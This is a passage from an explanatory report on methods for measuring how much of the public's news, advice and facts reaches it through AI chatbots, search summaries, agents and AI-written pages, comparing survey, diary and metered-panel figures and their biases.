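# Measuring how much of the public's information reaches it through AI systems

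## What counts as information that reaches people through AI

AI-mediated information is information that an AI system has worded or summarised before it reaches a person. It includes a chatbot's reply to a question about a rash, the AI-generated summary above Google's search results, and a web article written by AI. People have always got news, advice and everyday facts through intermediaries, but until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the words nearly always came from humans. Survey organisations, media regulators and AI companies now measure parts of this change, but nobody publishes a figure for the whole.

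Existing figures range from about 1% of people to about 60%. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter by the Reuters Institute, Oxford University's centre for the study of journalism, reports that across dozens of countries 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, though 10% use a chatbot for news in a given week. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

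Both can be right, because calling something a main source is a much stricter test than having read it at some point, and news is a small part of what people look up. Differences between countries also matter, but the choice of question matters more. Among the same 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in the same week, 13% used chatbots for news, about 40% used them to find information, and 60% read AI summaries. Comparing such numbers makes sense only after settling what counts as information, how it arrives, and what is being counted.

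### Four routes

AI-mediated information reaches people by four routes. The most familiar is an answer from an AI assistant, a conversational program such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that answers requests in its own words. For example, a tenant might ask ChatGPT whether a landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting. This is the easiest route to ask people about, because the tenant chose to use the assistant and will probably remember doing so.

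An AI summary is a machine-written answer on a search results page; Google calls its version AI Overviews. Someone who searches "how long do cooked lentils keep" and reads the two sentences above the links gets an AI's answer without choosing to. The Reuters Institute notes that Google disables these summaries for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead, but leaves them on for background questions. So the 60% who read AI summaries are probably reading much more about practical matters such as cooking than about elections.

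The newest way information reaches people through AI is in reports from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over a stretch of time using tools such as a web browser. For example, a traveller might ask Muse, Meta's personal agent, to watch the price of flights to Lagos, and two days later get a message saying that one airline has cut its fares and why. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch text of September 2026, describes an agent that keeps working after people close the app, gets back to them when something changes and makes suggestions unprompted. OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, the same month, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements, budgeting and software work among its tasks. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI extended it from Pro to Plus subscribers on 2 December. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Pulse*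 describes an earlier product that is closer to a newspaper, a morning briefing that ChatGPT prepares overnight after going through the user's past chats, email and calendar.

AI companies present their newer agents mostly as tools for completing tasks, and it is hard to tell from their launch material how much information people will get through them. But most tasks end with a report to the user. A survey that asks "how often do you ask an AI chatbot for information?" would miss reports that people receive without having asked a question. Agents also visit websites for people, which makes web traffic counts harder to interpret.

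The last case is the AI-written page. For example, a gardener searches for why tomato leaves curl, clicks through to an ordinary-looking gardening site, and reads an article that a language model wrote. The page may not disclose this. Self-report, meaning people's own accounts of what they did rather than records of it, is nearly useless here because people can't report what they didn't notice.

Information can pass through more than one route. For example, an AI summary may draw on AI-written pages, and an agent may read AI summaries. Each piece of information counts only toward the route that supplied the words the person finally read or heard, so that nothing is counted twice.

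The definition excludes feeds that only rank other people's content. Facebook, TikTok and the plain list of Google results all use machine learning to decide what a person sees first, and that has a large effect on what people know. But the posts and articles are still in their writers' words, and a reader can find out who wrote them. Including ranked content would also push the figure toward 100%, since nearly everyone who goes online sees it daily, and make it useless for tracking anything new. Someone worried about who decides which facts reach the public at all could fairly object that this leaves out the larger part of the problem, though ranking is an older question with its own methods. An AI-written post in a ranked feed counts like any other AI-written page.

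Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, makes a similar distinction. Its *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) puts search engines and social networks in a separate category of online intermediaries, since they often neither provide a news title nor produce the news. An AI assistant fits neither category well, because it passes on what other organisations found out, as an intermediary does, but also writes the text, as a publisher does.

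### Kinds of information, and some hard cases

News is reporting on recent public events. Advice is guidance on what a particular person should do, such as whether to see a doctor about a cough. Facts are everything else that people look up, such as a boiling point, a shop's opening hours or the plot of a film. These categories overlap, since a question like "Should I sell my shares after this morning's announcement?" could count as news or advice. But the share of information found to reach people through AI depends heavily on which categories a study includes.

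Media regulators usually count only news. Ofcom limits its framework to news and current affairs because its purpose is to protect democratic debate. The same limit would exclude most AI use. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025), which summarizes a large study of ChatGPT messages, puts 24% of usage under Seeking Information. This category includes specific facts, product research and recipes. Another 29% falls under Practical Guidance, which includes how-to advice, health questions and tutoring, along with some brainstorming that is hardly information. A measure that excludes advice would therefore cover about a quarter of ChatGPT use, and one that includes it would cover up to half.

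What people count as news depends on the questions they are asked first. *News consumption in the UK* (2013), an Ofcom report, warns readers not to compare its results with those of a similar 2012 study. The 2012 interviewers began by asking people which topics they considered to be news, which led people to think of a wider range, including sport and celebrity gossip. In 2013 the interviewers asked about news habits straight away and got lower figures for platforms and sources.

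Summarizing an article is a borderline case. Suppose someone pastes a long newspaper article into an assistant and asks for the main points. This counts because, although the newspaper gathered the facts, the person reads the assistant's selection and wording of them. Published statistics treat summaries inconsistently. The categories that eDiscovery Today lists put "summary generation" under Writing, with editing and fiction, so a total of only the Seeking Information messages leaves it out. In the Reuters Institute survey, 34% of the people who use chatbots for news ask for summaries, and all of them count as getting news from AI. Translation is also treated inconsistently. The ChatGPT study puts it under Writing, while a third of chatbot news users give translating stories into their preferred language as a reason for using chatbots.

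A tutoring session raises a different problem, which is how many times to count it. If a pupil spends forty minutes on quadratic equations with an assistant, the session counts, because explanations are information. An occasion here means one instance of a person getting a piece of information from any source. A company counting messages on its servers might find thirty occasions in that session, while a researcher asking the pupil about yesterday would hear about one. The choice matters because tutoring and teaching make up 10.2% of all ChatGPT messages. Treating one session on one subject as a single occasion seems the better rule, because people would count a school lesson or a television programme that way, and the aim is to compare AI with those.

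An AI summary that appears on the screen but goes unread is not an occasion, because nobody got any information from it. A record of web browsing shows only that the page opened, not whether anyone read the summary. Ofcom has met the same problem with news in social media feeds. In *Measuring media plurality*, an annex to its work on online news, it says that if it used software to record people's screens, it would consider setting a minimum viewing time for engagement and would log as exposure everything that merely appeared. Asking people does not settle the matter either. In the chart accompanying Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 10% of US adults were not sure whether they ever read AI summaries.

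Finally, suppose a friend says that, according to her chatbot, magnesium helps with sleep. This does not count, because she is using her own words and may have changed the answer. A screenshot she forwards does count. The same rule excludes an article that a journalist writes herself after asking an assistant for background. The line is somewhat arbitrary, and it means that every estimate of AI-mediated information understates how widely AI answers spread. But no instrument records private conversations, and audience researchers never credited newspapers with the stories their readers retold.

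### How researchers measured older media

Audience research grew up around radio and television, where broadcasters cannot tell who is listening. The American firm Nielsen attached a recording device, the Audimeter, to sets in a sample of homes, and extended the method from radio to television in 1950, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications. The device recorded when the set was on and which channel it was tuned to, as EBSCO's *Nielsen ratings* explains, but not who, if anyone, was in the room. To learn that, Nielsen asked families to write down their viewing in paper diaries.

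The obvious weakness of diaries was that procrastinators often waited until the end of a month-long measuring period to fill them in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nielsen ‘people meter’ changed the TV ratings game 25 years ago*. In 1987 Nielsen put people meters into 2,000 homes. Each member of the household had their own button, according to Eyes of Generation's *Countdown #76*, a history of television, so one device could record both the channel and who was watching. Researchers had many other methods by then. Beville's *Audience Ratings* (1988) compares several, including telephoning people to ask what is on at that moment, telephoning to ask what they watched earlier, and "roster recall", in which an interviewer shows people a list of programmes to jog their memories.

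The equivalent for the web is the metered panel, whose members install software that records what their devices visit. Ofcom uses a UK panel of around 10,000 members, run by the research firm Ipsos. Television, radio and the web each have their own measurement system in Britain, and Ofcom says that nobody can reconcile them into one picture of the news a person gets. To compare media, it therefore uses a survey that asks people which sources they use and how often.

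All of these methods relied on a known list of outlets and on each outlet giving everybody the same content. A meter records a channel, a roster lists programmes, and a survey lists outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian. A researcher who knew that a household had watched the nine o'clock news on a certain channel could watch the same broadcast.

Neither assumption holds for AI. "ChatGPT" on a list of outlets covers answers about court rulings, recipes and homework problems, drawn from sources the person may never see named. "Google" covers visits with and without an AI summary. Meta lets people talk to Muse inside WhatsApp, where a metered panel would most likely log an agent's report as time spent messaging. As for sameness, two people who ask an assistant the same question get differently worded answers, shaped by their earlier chats and how each phrased the question. There is no public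 archive of these answers, and the only copies are in the user's history and on the company's servers.

Some of the measurement problems predate AI. Ofcom was already concerned that when someone reads a BBC article in the Apple News app, the visit might be recorded as BBC, Apple News, or both. Its tracking software can show how long people spend on a search engine or social network, but not which articles they read there. A researcher can still find and read the BBC article, because everyone gets the same text, but AI answers have no such common text.

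### Reach, share and main source

Reach is the percentage of people who used a source at least once in a period, such as a week. It is the simplest and most widely published measure. Share is the proportion of all occasions (occasion share) or all minutes (time share) that came through a source. The main-source figure is the percentage of people who name a source as the one they rely on most.

For occasion share the formula is

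share = Σ (wᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ Σ (wᵢ × nᵢ)

where *i* runs over the people in the study, aᵢ is the number of occasions on which person *i* got information through AI, nᵢ is the number of occasions that person had from all sources, and wᵢ is the person's survey weight, which is how much he or she counts toward the total. With minutes in place of occasions the formula gives time share. It adds everyone up first and divides afterwards; averaging each person's own percentage instead gives attention share, which bears more on influence.

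Suppose 100 people, each with a weight of 1, get information on 1,000 occasions in one week, for a total of 6,000 minutes. Forty of them use an AI assistant, making 100 one-minute look-ups in total. Five call it their main source.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 40 users ÷ 100 people | 40% |
| Occasion share | 100 AI look-ups ÷ 1,000 occasions | 10% |
| Main source | 5 people ÷ 100 people | 5% |
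| Time share | 100 AI minutes ÷ 6,000 minutes | 1.7% |

The same week of behaviour gives four different figures, all correct, and the largest is 24 times the smallest. A newspaper could print any of them under the headline "how many people get their information from AI".

The measures also respond differently to change. If the forty users doubled their look-ups with the assistant to 200, replacing 100 they would have made elsewhere, occasion share would double to 20% and reach would stay at 40%. Measuring over a year instead of a week would raise reach even if no one's habits changed, because more people would have tried the assistant at least once, but share would stay about the same. The main-source figure changes least readily. It would be zero even if all 100 people consulted the assistant every day as their second choice.

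There is disagreement over whether to count occasions or minutes. Ofcom's measure for comparing media, share of reference, is similar to a share of occasions because it adds up how often people say they use each source. Ofcom uses frequency because respondents rarely have an accurate sense of how long they spent. Labo, responding to an Ofcom consultation, called this a solid basis but objected that it weights all references equally, even though people spend very different amounts of time on each source and some readers only flick through the Metro newspaper. The criticism is fair for newspapers and broadcasts, but counting minutes would understate AI's role. An assistant's selling point is that it shortens the search, so a one-minute answer that replaces ten minutes of reading would count for a tenth as much time as the reading it replaced.

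Occasion share probably comes nearest to what people mean when they ask how much of the public's information arrives through AI, but it is hard to measure. Counting AI look-ups is feasible, but calculating a share also requires counting every other occasion on which people get information, including radio in the car, a leaflet at the pharmacy and a question to a colleague. Reach only requires counting people, which largely explains why most published figures are for reach.

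### Samples, weights and error

The example above counted all 100 people. Real studies question or track a sample and infer the rest, and they can go wrong in two different ways.

Random error arises because another sample of the same size, chosen in the same way, would give a slightly different result. For a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and the true value lies within that distance of the estimate in 95 samples out of 100. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults, has a published margin of ±2.8 percentage points. The formula gives at most ±2.4 points, when *p* is 50%. The difference is most likely due to weighting, which reduces a sample's precision to that of a smaller one, here about 1,225 people.

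Small percentages need particular care. In a survey of 1,690 people, a result of 1% means about 17 respondents, with a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, or half the estimate itself.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. One cause is faulty memory. When Ofcom compared survey answers with tracking data, it found that more people visit news websites than say they do, so surveys understate online news use. Another cause is the choice of whom to ask. A probability panel, such as Pew's American Trends Panel, is a standing group of respondents whom researchers recruited by random selection from the population. An opt-in panel is a standing group of volunteers. It is cheaper, but its members are people who go online and like answering questionnaires, which may well make them more likely than average to have tried an AI assistant.

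Weighting corrects part of this. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the example are under 30, compared with 30% of the population they represent. Each person under 30 then gets a weight of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, and each of the other 80 gets 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. If 16 of the younger group and 24 of the older group use the assistant, weighted reach is 16 × 1.5 + 24 × 0.875 = 45%, up from 40%. Occasion share also rises. If everyone had ten occasions in the week and the younger group made 60 of the 100 look-ups, the formula gives (60 × 1.5 + 40 × 0.875) ÷ 1,000 = 12.5%, up from 10%.

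Weights can only correct for differences that the researchers know about. If the volunteers under 30 are keener on AI than other people under 30, weighting by age counts each of them one and a half times and leaves the bias in place. Weighting also cannot correct for use that the instrument never records, which researchers call undercoverage. OpenAI's published usage statistics draw on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. An employee who looks things up all day through a company account does not appear in them, however large the sample is.

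## Surveys and diaries

Most published figures on AI and information come from surveys. Surveys are cheap, and one questionnaire covers every device and app people use, including work laptops, which metered panels can't track. But surveys record only what people say they did, and the answers depend on who replies, how the question is worded, and what people noticed and remember.

### From a postal address to a percentage

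The finding that 13% of Americans use chatbots for news comes from a panel that Pew recruits by mail. Pew writes to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It asks the adult with the next birthday to join, so that the household member most eager to take part doesn't simply volunteer. Gottfried and colleagues report that Pew invited 5,854 panel members to take the February 2026 survey and 5,119 replied, 189 by telephone and the rest online.

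That is a response rate of 87%, but Pew had lost most people earlier. Only 12% of those it first approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to the panel joined, and 40% of those who joined were still active by February. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

Weighting then makes the sample more like the population. Pew matches respondents to benchmarks on age, education, race, religion, region, party, 2024 turnout and how often they go online. It also matches them on volunteering, presumably because people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys. The adjustment for internet use probably matters most for measuring AI use. Weighting as a whole only lowered the share who said they use chatbots from 51% to 49%. But the benchmarks may miss other differences between the 3% who stayed and everyone else.

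Finally, the estimate depends on how the question is asked. Pew asked everyone whether they ever use an AI chatbot, and showed a list of purposes only to the 49% who said yes. Of these users, 27% said they use chatbots to get news, which is 13% of the whole sample. Pew counted the other half, who never saw the news question, as not getting news this way.

Many international surveys do not select respondents at random. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) used the polling company YouGov, which filled quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning from volunteers on its online panels. They note that nobody can calculate a conventional margin of error for such a sample, and they generally ignore differences of two percentage points or less.

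### What the main surveys found

The Reuters Institute's latest annual *Digital News Report* (2026) is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose to 10%, from 7% a year earlier. In the youngest age group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest.

According to the Reuters Institute, 18% of the people who follow news most intensively get some of it from chatbots, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Because chatbot users also tend to get the most news from other sources, AI's share of all news occasions is probably well below what a reach of 10% might suggest.

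The Reuters Institute also asked people in 27 markets whether they click through to the original source. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, against 19% from a search engine. The gap is mostly because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all. Among those who do, 42% said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

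Press Gazette puts weekly use of AI for news at 14% in South Korea, 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom. The Reuters Institute found that most of the growth was in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe.

Simon and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025, repeating a survey from 2024. The survey focused on journalism but also covered other uses of AI. The share of people who had used any generative AI in the past week rose from 18% to 34%. Use for getting information rose from 11% to 24% and use for news from 3% to 6%, so four times as many people used AI for information as for news in 2025.

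Part of the jump from 11% to 24% may come from a change in the questionnaire. The 24% appears to include everyone who ticked at least one task from a list, and the 2025 list had a new item, "Researching a topic", which 15% ticked. Some of them would have ticked "answering factual questions" or "asking advice" anyway, but people have more chances to say yes to a longer list. Those two older items are safer evidence of growth because they appeared in both years, and each rose from 6% to 11%.

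The same survey has the best international figure for AI summaries. On average across its six countries, 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week, and the share ranged from 70% in Argentina to 29% in France. The survey's averages weight each country equally, so six million Danes count as much as some 340 million Americans. A figure for the six countries' combined population would be closer to the American one.

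Official statisticians have asked less specific questions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that about a third of EU residents aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in the three months before its 2025 survey. It divides that use into private life, work and formal education, so the figures don't show how many people were looking for information.

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information related to that year's midterms. A study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, produced a higher estimate for the general election of July 2024, even though far fewer people used chatbots then. Luettgau, Kirk, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge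 as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimated that up to 13% of eligible British voters had used AI to find political information relevant to their choice in the week before the vote.

These two numbers are not evidence of a decline, because a general election attracts more interest than midterms and "political information" is a broader category than information about an election. It includes, for example, a voter's question about how the tax system works.

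### How much of the difference is wording

Between August 2025 and August 2026, Pew asked members of one panel a series of questions about AI, so the sampling method stayed the same while the questions varied.

| Date | What Pew asked US adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | How often they get news from chatbots | 2% often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely, 75% never |
| December 2025 | Where they go first when news breaks | 1% chatbots, 28% search engines |
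| February 2026 | Whether they ever use chatbots to get news | 13% yes |
| February 2026 | Whether they ever use chatbots to search for information | 42% yes |
| February 2026 | Whether they ever read AI summaries | 60% yes, 30% no, 10% not sure |
| August 2026 | How often they get news from chatbots | 3% often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely, 65% never |
| August 2026 | How often they come across AI summaries | 77% at least sometimes, 9% not sure |

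The two August questions about news are the best evidence of real change, because Pew charts both years on the same scale. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that the proportion getting news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%. Each survey had more than 5,100 respondents, and Pew's published margin for the 2025 sample implies an uncertainty of about ±1.5 points on the difference, so chance can't account for the six-point rise.

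The share of people who ever get news from chatbots, counting "often", "sometimes" and "rarely" together, was 25% in August 2025 and 35% in August 2026. A steady rise would put it at about 30% in February, halfway between, but Pew got 13%. That 17-point gap is larger than the whole year's growth, so it must come mainly from the way Pew asked the question in February.

The response scale probably explains much of the difference. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about a news story twice can choose "rarely" if it is offered, but will often say no to a yes-or-no question, even one with the word "ever". The 13% falls between 9% and 15%, the figures for "at least sometimes", which suggests that people take "do you ever" to mean "do you habitually".

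The surveys also differ in who was given the news question. In February, anyone who said they don't use chatbots skipped it. In the August 2025 questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 177* (2025), the question went to everybody who got any news on a phone, computer or tablet, which was 4,882 of 5,153 respondents. Someone who doesn't think of herself as a chatbot user but has occasionally asked one about the news could answer "rarely" in August but would have skipped the question in February.

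The other items in each list may also have affected the answers. In February "to get news" appeared in a list with "to search for information", and a respondent who had asked about a court ruling might have ticked only the second. In August chatbots were listed with podcasts, newsletters and social media as ways of getting news. When Pew asks about social media, it defines news for respondents as information about events and issues that go beyond friends and family, but it gave no definition with the chatbot question. So part of the difference between 13% for news and 42% for information reflects how people label their own questions. Most of it is probably real, since people look up many things that aren't news.

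The 1% from December comes from a far narrower question. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports on 3,560 adults who had to pick one first stop, so the result leaves out second choices, as main-source figures do. St. Aubin points out that those who go to a search engine may see an AI summary there. If all of them did, AI would supply the first account of breaking news to 29% of adults. The true figure is surely far nearer 1%, because Google turns its summaries off for many breaking stories, but the survey is consistent with any figure from 1% to 29%.

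Surveys can also miss AI summaries that people read outside breaking news. Reed (2026) reports in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. Someone who reads an AI summary about a trade dispute would most likely tell Pew that she got the news from search, so a question about chatbots would miss it.

The figures for AI summaries differ mainly because the surveys used different verbs. In February people were asked whether they ever "read" the summaries, and in August how often they "come across" them, but many people see a summary and scroll past it. When the same question was asked in two different years, the share of adults who said they came across summaries often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy says Google may be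 showing more summaries, people may be noticing them more, or both.

A change in a question's wording can also hide growth. Through 2025, Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and 34% said yes that year. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use it, and 44% said yes. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the real rise was probably more than ten points.

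Results also differ between survey organisations. In the Reuters Institute's data, weekly use of chatbots for news in the US stayed at 6% between 2025 and 2026, whereas Pew's figure rose by two-thirds. Timing might explain some of this, because the Reuters Institute published in June and Pew ran its second survey in late August. But Pew also found that the share of people who often get news from chatbots barely moved, from 2% to 3%, and that most of the growth was among those who do so sometimes or rarely. Many of them would truthfully say no if asked whether they had done so in the past week. If so, both organisations are right, and occasional use has grown more than weekly use.

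### What people misremember, miss or keep quiet

Faulty memory is the oldest of these problems. Markus Prior's *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009) compared Americans' survey answers about watching network television news with the audiences that Nielsen's meters recorded. The survey figures were about three times too high on average, and up to eight times too high for some groups, but they rose and fell roughly in step with the meter readings. This suggests that repeated surveys of AI use can get the trend right even when the level is badly wrong.

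Prior's factor of three doesn't carry over to AI. Ofcom found the opposite error for news websites, which people visit more often than they say. Watching the evening news was a fixed habit that people felt they ought to have, so they probably answered from the habit and forgot the evenings they missed. A visit to a website is brief and easy to forget. Asking a chatbot a quick question seems more like visiting a website, so surveys may well undercount how often people do it, although most users will remember that they use a chatbot at all.

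Errors also vary from person to person. In a meta-analysis, Parry, Davidson, Sewall and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 comparisons between what people said about their use of phones, social media and other digital media and what their devices had logged. The average correlation was 0.38, so people's answers accounted for about 14% of the variation in recorded use (0.38 squared). Surveys are therefore weak at separating heavy users from light ones, and this weakens any estimate of share that multiplies the number of users by how often they say they use AI.

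Some people misjudge whether what they read came from an AI. In France, 29% of respondents told Simon and colleagues that they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, although Google had not yet launched AI Overviews there. Some had probably used Bing or another search engine with AI answers, and others may have counted ChatGPT as a search engine. But Google dominates search in France, so much of the 29% is likely to be confusion, perhaps with the short website extracts that Google has shown above its results for years. The same confusion in the UK or the US would inflate their figures. People elsewhere must also mistake some AI summaries for ordinary extracts, and nobody has established which error is larger.

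Surveys are even worse at measuring how often people read AI-written pages. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, such as dating and professional profiles. The participants did no better than guessing, even though the language models in the study were older than ChatGPT. A survey question about how often people read AI-written articles would mostly measure how suspicious respondents are. In Simon and colleagues' six-country survey, about 15% said they often or always suspect unlabelled AI use in the news, with 30% in Argentina and around 10% in Japan and Europe.

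Embarrassment might lead people to hide their use of AI, but direct evidence on this is thin. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why they don't, and 3% called fear of other people's judgement a major reason, while another 11% called it a minor one. This suggests little stigma, though the question can't identify people who use chatbots but deny it, who would cause any underreporting. Most respondents also answered online without an interviewer, which tends to make people franker. Any underreporting is probably concentrated in uses that people have more reason to hide, such as getting help with homework.

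People may also overreport behavior that sounds responsible, such as checking the original source. In a survey by Simon and colleagues, 33% of people who saw AI answers in search said they always or often click the links. The Reuters Institute warns that its click figures may be distorted by faulty memory and by people giving the answer that sounds good. Recorded clicks, which the next section covers, are far rarer.

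Online surveys also miss people who are offline. Simon and colleagues note that these people are typically older, poorer and less educated than average, and that volunteers for online panels tend to be better educated and more politically active. Almost no one who is offline uses chatbots, so a survey result of 10% means about 9% of all adults if a tenth of a country's adults are offline, and about 5% if half are. The error is therefore minor in Denmark but could be large in some of the African and Asian markets where the Reuters Institute found the strongest growth.

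The effect of relying on volunteers is harder to isolate, but two US surveys allow a rough check. Simon and colleagues, who surveyed volunteers, found that 36% of Americans used generative AI weekly in June 2025. Gottfried and colleagues, who used a random sample, found that 34% used chatbots at least several times a week in February 2026, and another 15% used them less often, some of them presumably about once a week. The volunteers' figure is somewhat high for a survey taken eight months earlier. Online panels also have a newer problem, covered in the section on donated chat histories: some respondents now get AI to answer for them.

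### Diaries and prompts during the day

People have less to remember when they are asked about an event soon after it happens. In a diary study, they write down what they did as the day goes on, or reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. Nielsen's families filled in their paper diaries weeks late, which made them unreliable, but a phone app can record the time of each entry and block late ones.

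Diaries suit the question of share unusually well because they record everything else a person did as well as the AI use. If a participant notes every time she finds something out and where it came from, the researcher can calculate the occasion share by dividing the number of occasions that involved AI by the total number of occasions, which no ordinary survey supplies.

Standard time-use diaries are too coarse to capture brief uses of AI. The American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers phone people and go through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., records one main activity at a time. It would count a one-minute question to Gemini about oven temperatures as part of "cooking". A diary that captures AI use has to ask specifically about information, but people who must log twenty small look-ups a day soon get tired of it. Some will log fewer than they make, and others will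 look things up less often.

Experience sampling does not require participants to keep a log. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s using electronic pagers, which phones have since replaced. The phone buzzes at random moments, and the participant answers a few questions about what they have just been doing.

Suppose an app prompts people six times in a 16-hour waking day, asking each time what they have looked up in the past 30 minutes and where. The prompts cover 3 of the 16 hours, so a participant who consults an AI assistant three times a day will report, on average, 3 × 3/16 = 0.56 of those occasions. The researcher multiplies by 16/3 to estimate the daily total. That estimate is too noisy to use for one person on one day, but a thousand such people would report about 3,900 occasions over a week, which is enough to compare AI with search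 engines, friends and the radio by age group.

The method has limitations that no formula can correct. Few people will agree to 42 interruptions a week, and those who do are unrepresentative. People may ignore the phone while driving, working or watching a film, so the missing moments aren't random. The prompts may also change behaviour by making people notice how often they use ChatGPT. Someone who mistakes an AI summary for an extract from a website is as likely to do so after 30 minutes as after a week. Asking for a screenshot of the answer would help with that, because the researcher could then classify it, but it demands more of participants and raises privacy concerns.

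Because these methods are expensive, it makes sense to use them as a check on surveys. A few hundred members of a large panel could answer the usual questionnaire and then spend a week answering prompts. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether people who say "sometimes" mean twice a week or twice a year.

### Better questions

Surveys will remain the main instrument, so they are worth improving. Many of their problems come from vague frequency terms, undefined concepts and the assumption that respondents know what they were looking at. The questions below would substantially reduce these problems.

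| Question | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Yesterday, did you ask an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, anything you wanted to know? | People no longer have to decide what "sometimes" means or remember further back than a day |
| Think of the last time you looked something up. Where did the answer come from? (Chatbot, AI summary, website, person, other) | It compares AI with everything else and stops people from averaging in their heads |
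| Here is a picture of a search page. In your last search, did you see a box like the marked one? Did you read it? | It separates seeing from reading, and AI summaries from other boxes |
| In the past week, did you ask a chatbot about any of these: politics, a local event, a war, the economy, sport? | Respondents don't have to agree on what "news" is |
| In the past week, did an AI tool send you a report or briefing that you had not asked for that day? | It covers agents, which questions about asking leave out |

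The second question is the most useful. Each respondent reports one occasion, so the weighted percentage who say "chatbot" or "AI summary" estimates AI's share of the average person's look-ups, which is close to attention share. The estimate is still incomplete because people also learn things without looking them up, and respondents would not think to mention a headline they heard on the car radio. Researchers would also have to spread the interviews over the day and the week, or the answers would mostly cover what people look up in the evening.

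Changing a question breaks the trend. Pew's 2018 and 2025 surveys on breaking news offered different lists of answers, so Pew advises caution in comparing them, even though the proportion turning first to a preferred news organisation fell from 54% to 36%. Researchers can measure the effect of a change by giving the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the other half, as Pew did in August 2025 with two descriptions of printed news. Random assignment makes the halves alike apart from chance, so any gap between their answers larger than chance would explain must be due to the wording. The same experiment with "do you ever" and "how often" would show how much of the 17-point gap in the chatbot figures comes from the question.

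## Panels whose devices record browsing

A metered panel does not rely on people's memory, because software records each web page as a person opens it. But the software covers only the devices and programs it runs on, and it records little or nothing when people use AI assistants through phone apps.

### From recruitment to a row of data

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* used KnowledgePanel Digital, a metered panel run by Ipsos. Ipsos recruits a large US survey panel by post, from the same kind of address file that Pew uses, and invites members who have a suitable phone, tablet or computer to join the metered panel. According to the study's methodology, those who join must install a tracking app on at least one device. Ipsos gives households without internet a device and a free connection so that they can answer surveys, but it doesn't invite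 them to the metered panel.

Most other metered panels consist of volunteers, and many volunteers also refuse the meter. Bosch and Revilla (2022), in *When survey science met web tracking*, report that when the survey company Netquest invited members of its opt-in panels to install a meter, between 28% (in the United States) and 53% (in Colombia) agreed. Those who refuse probably care more about privacy than those who accept, but whether they also use AI less is unknown.

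In *GESIS Surf*, Ramirez, Mangold and Stier (2026) describe a meter they built at a German social science institute. It is a Chrome and Firefox extension that stays inactive until the participant consents and logs in with a personal user name. It then checks each site against a list of rules stored on the participant's computer. On most sites it records everything. On bank and webmail sites it keeps the site's name but not the address or contents of the page, and on pornographic sites it drops the name as well, but it still logs clicks and scrolling on both kinds of site. Participants can also stop the recording for 15 minutes by switching on a private mode.

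Some commercial meters are apps that run all the time, and others are proxies, which send a device's internet traffic through a company's server. Bosch and Revilla note that Apple's terms forbid tracking apps on iPhones, so panels generally use proxies there. Pew's respondents had to install a VPN, which also routes traffic through another company's servers.

These panels produce a long table with one row for each page visit. In Pew's data, a row held a code for the panel member, a description of the device, the address of the page, the time the person opened it, and how long they stayed. If someone searched Google for "how long do cooked lentils keep", the row contained those words, because Google puts search terms in the page address. Some companies remove the search terms. *Exposed* (2025), a study of online privacy, used a YouGov panel of 1,200 US adults whose meter blanked everything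 after the name of Google's search page, so the researchers knew that someone had searched but not for what.

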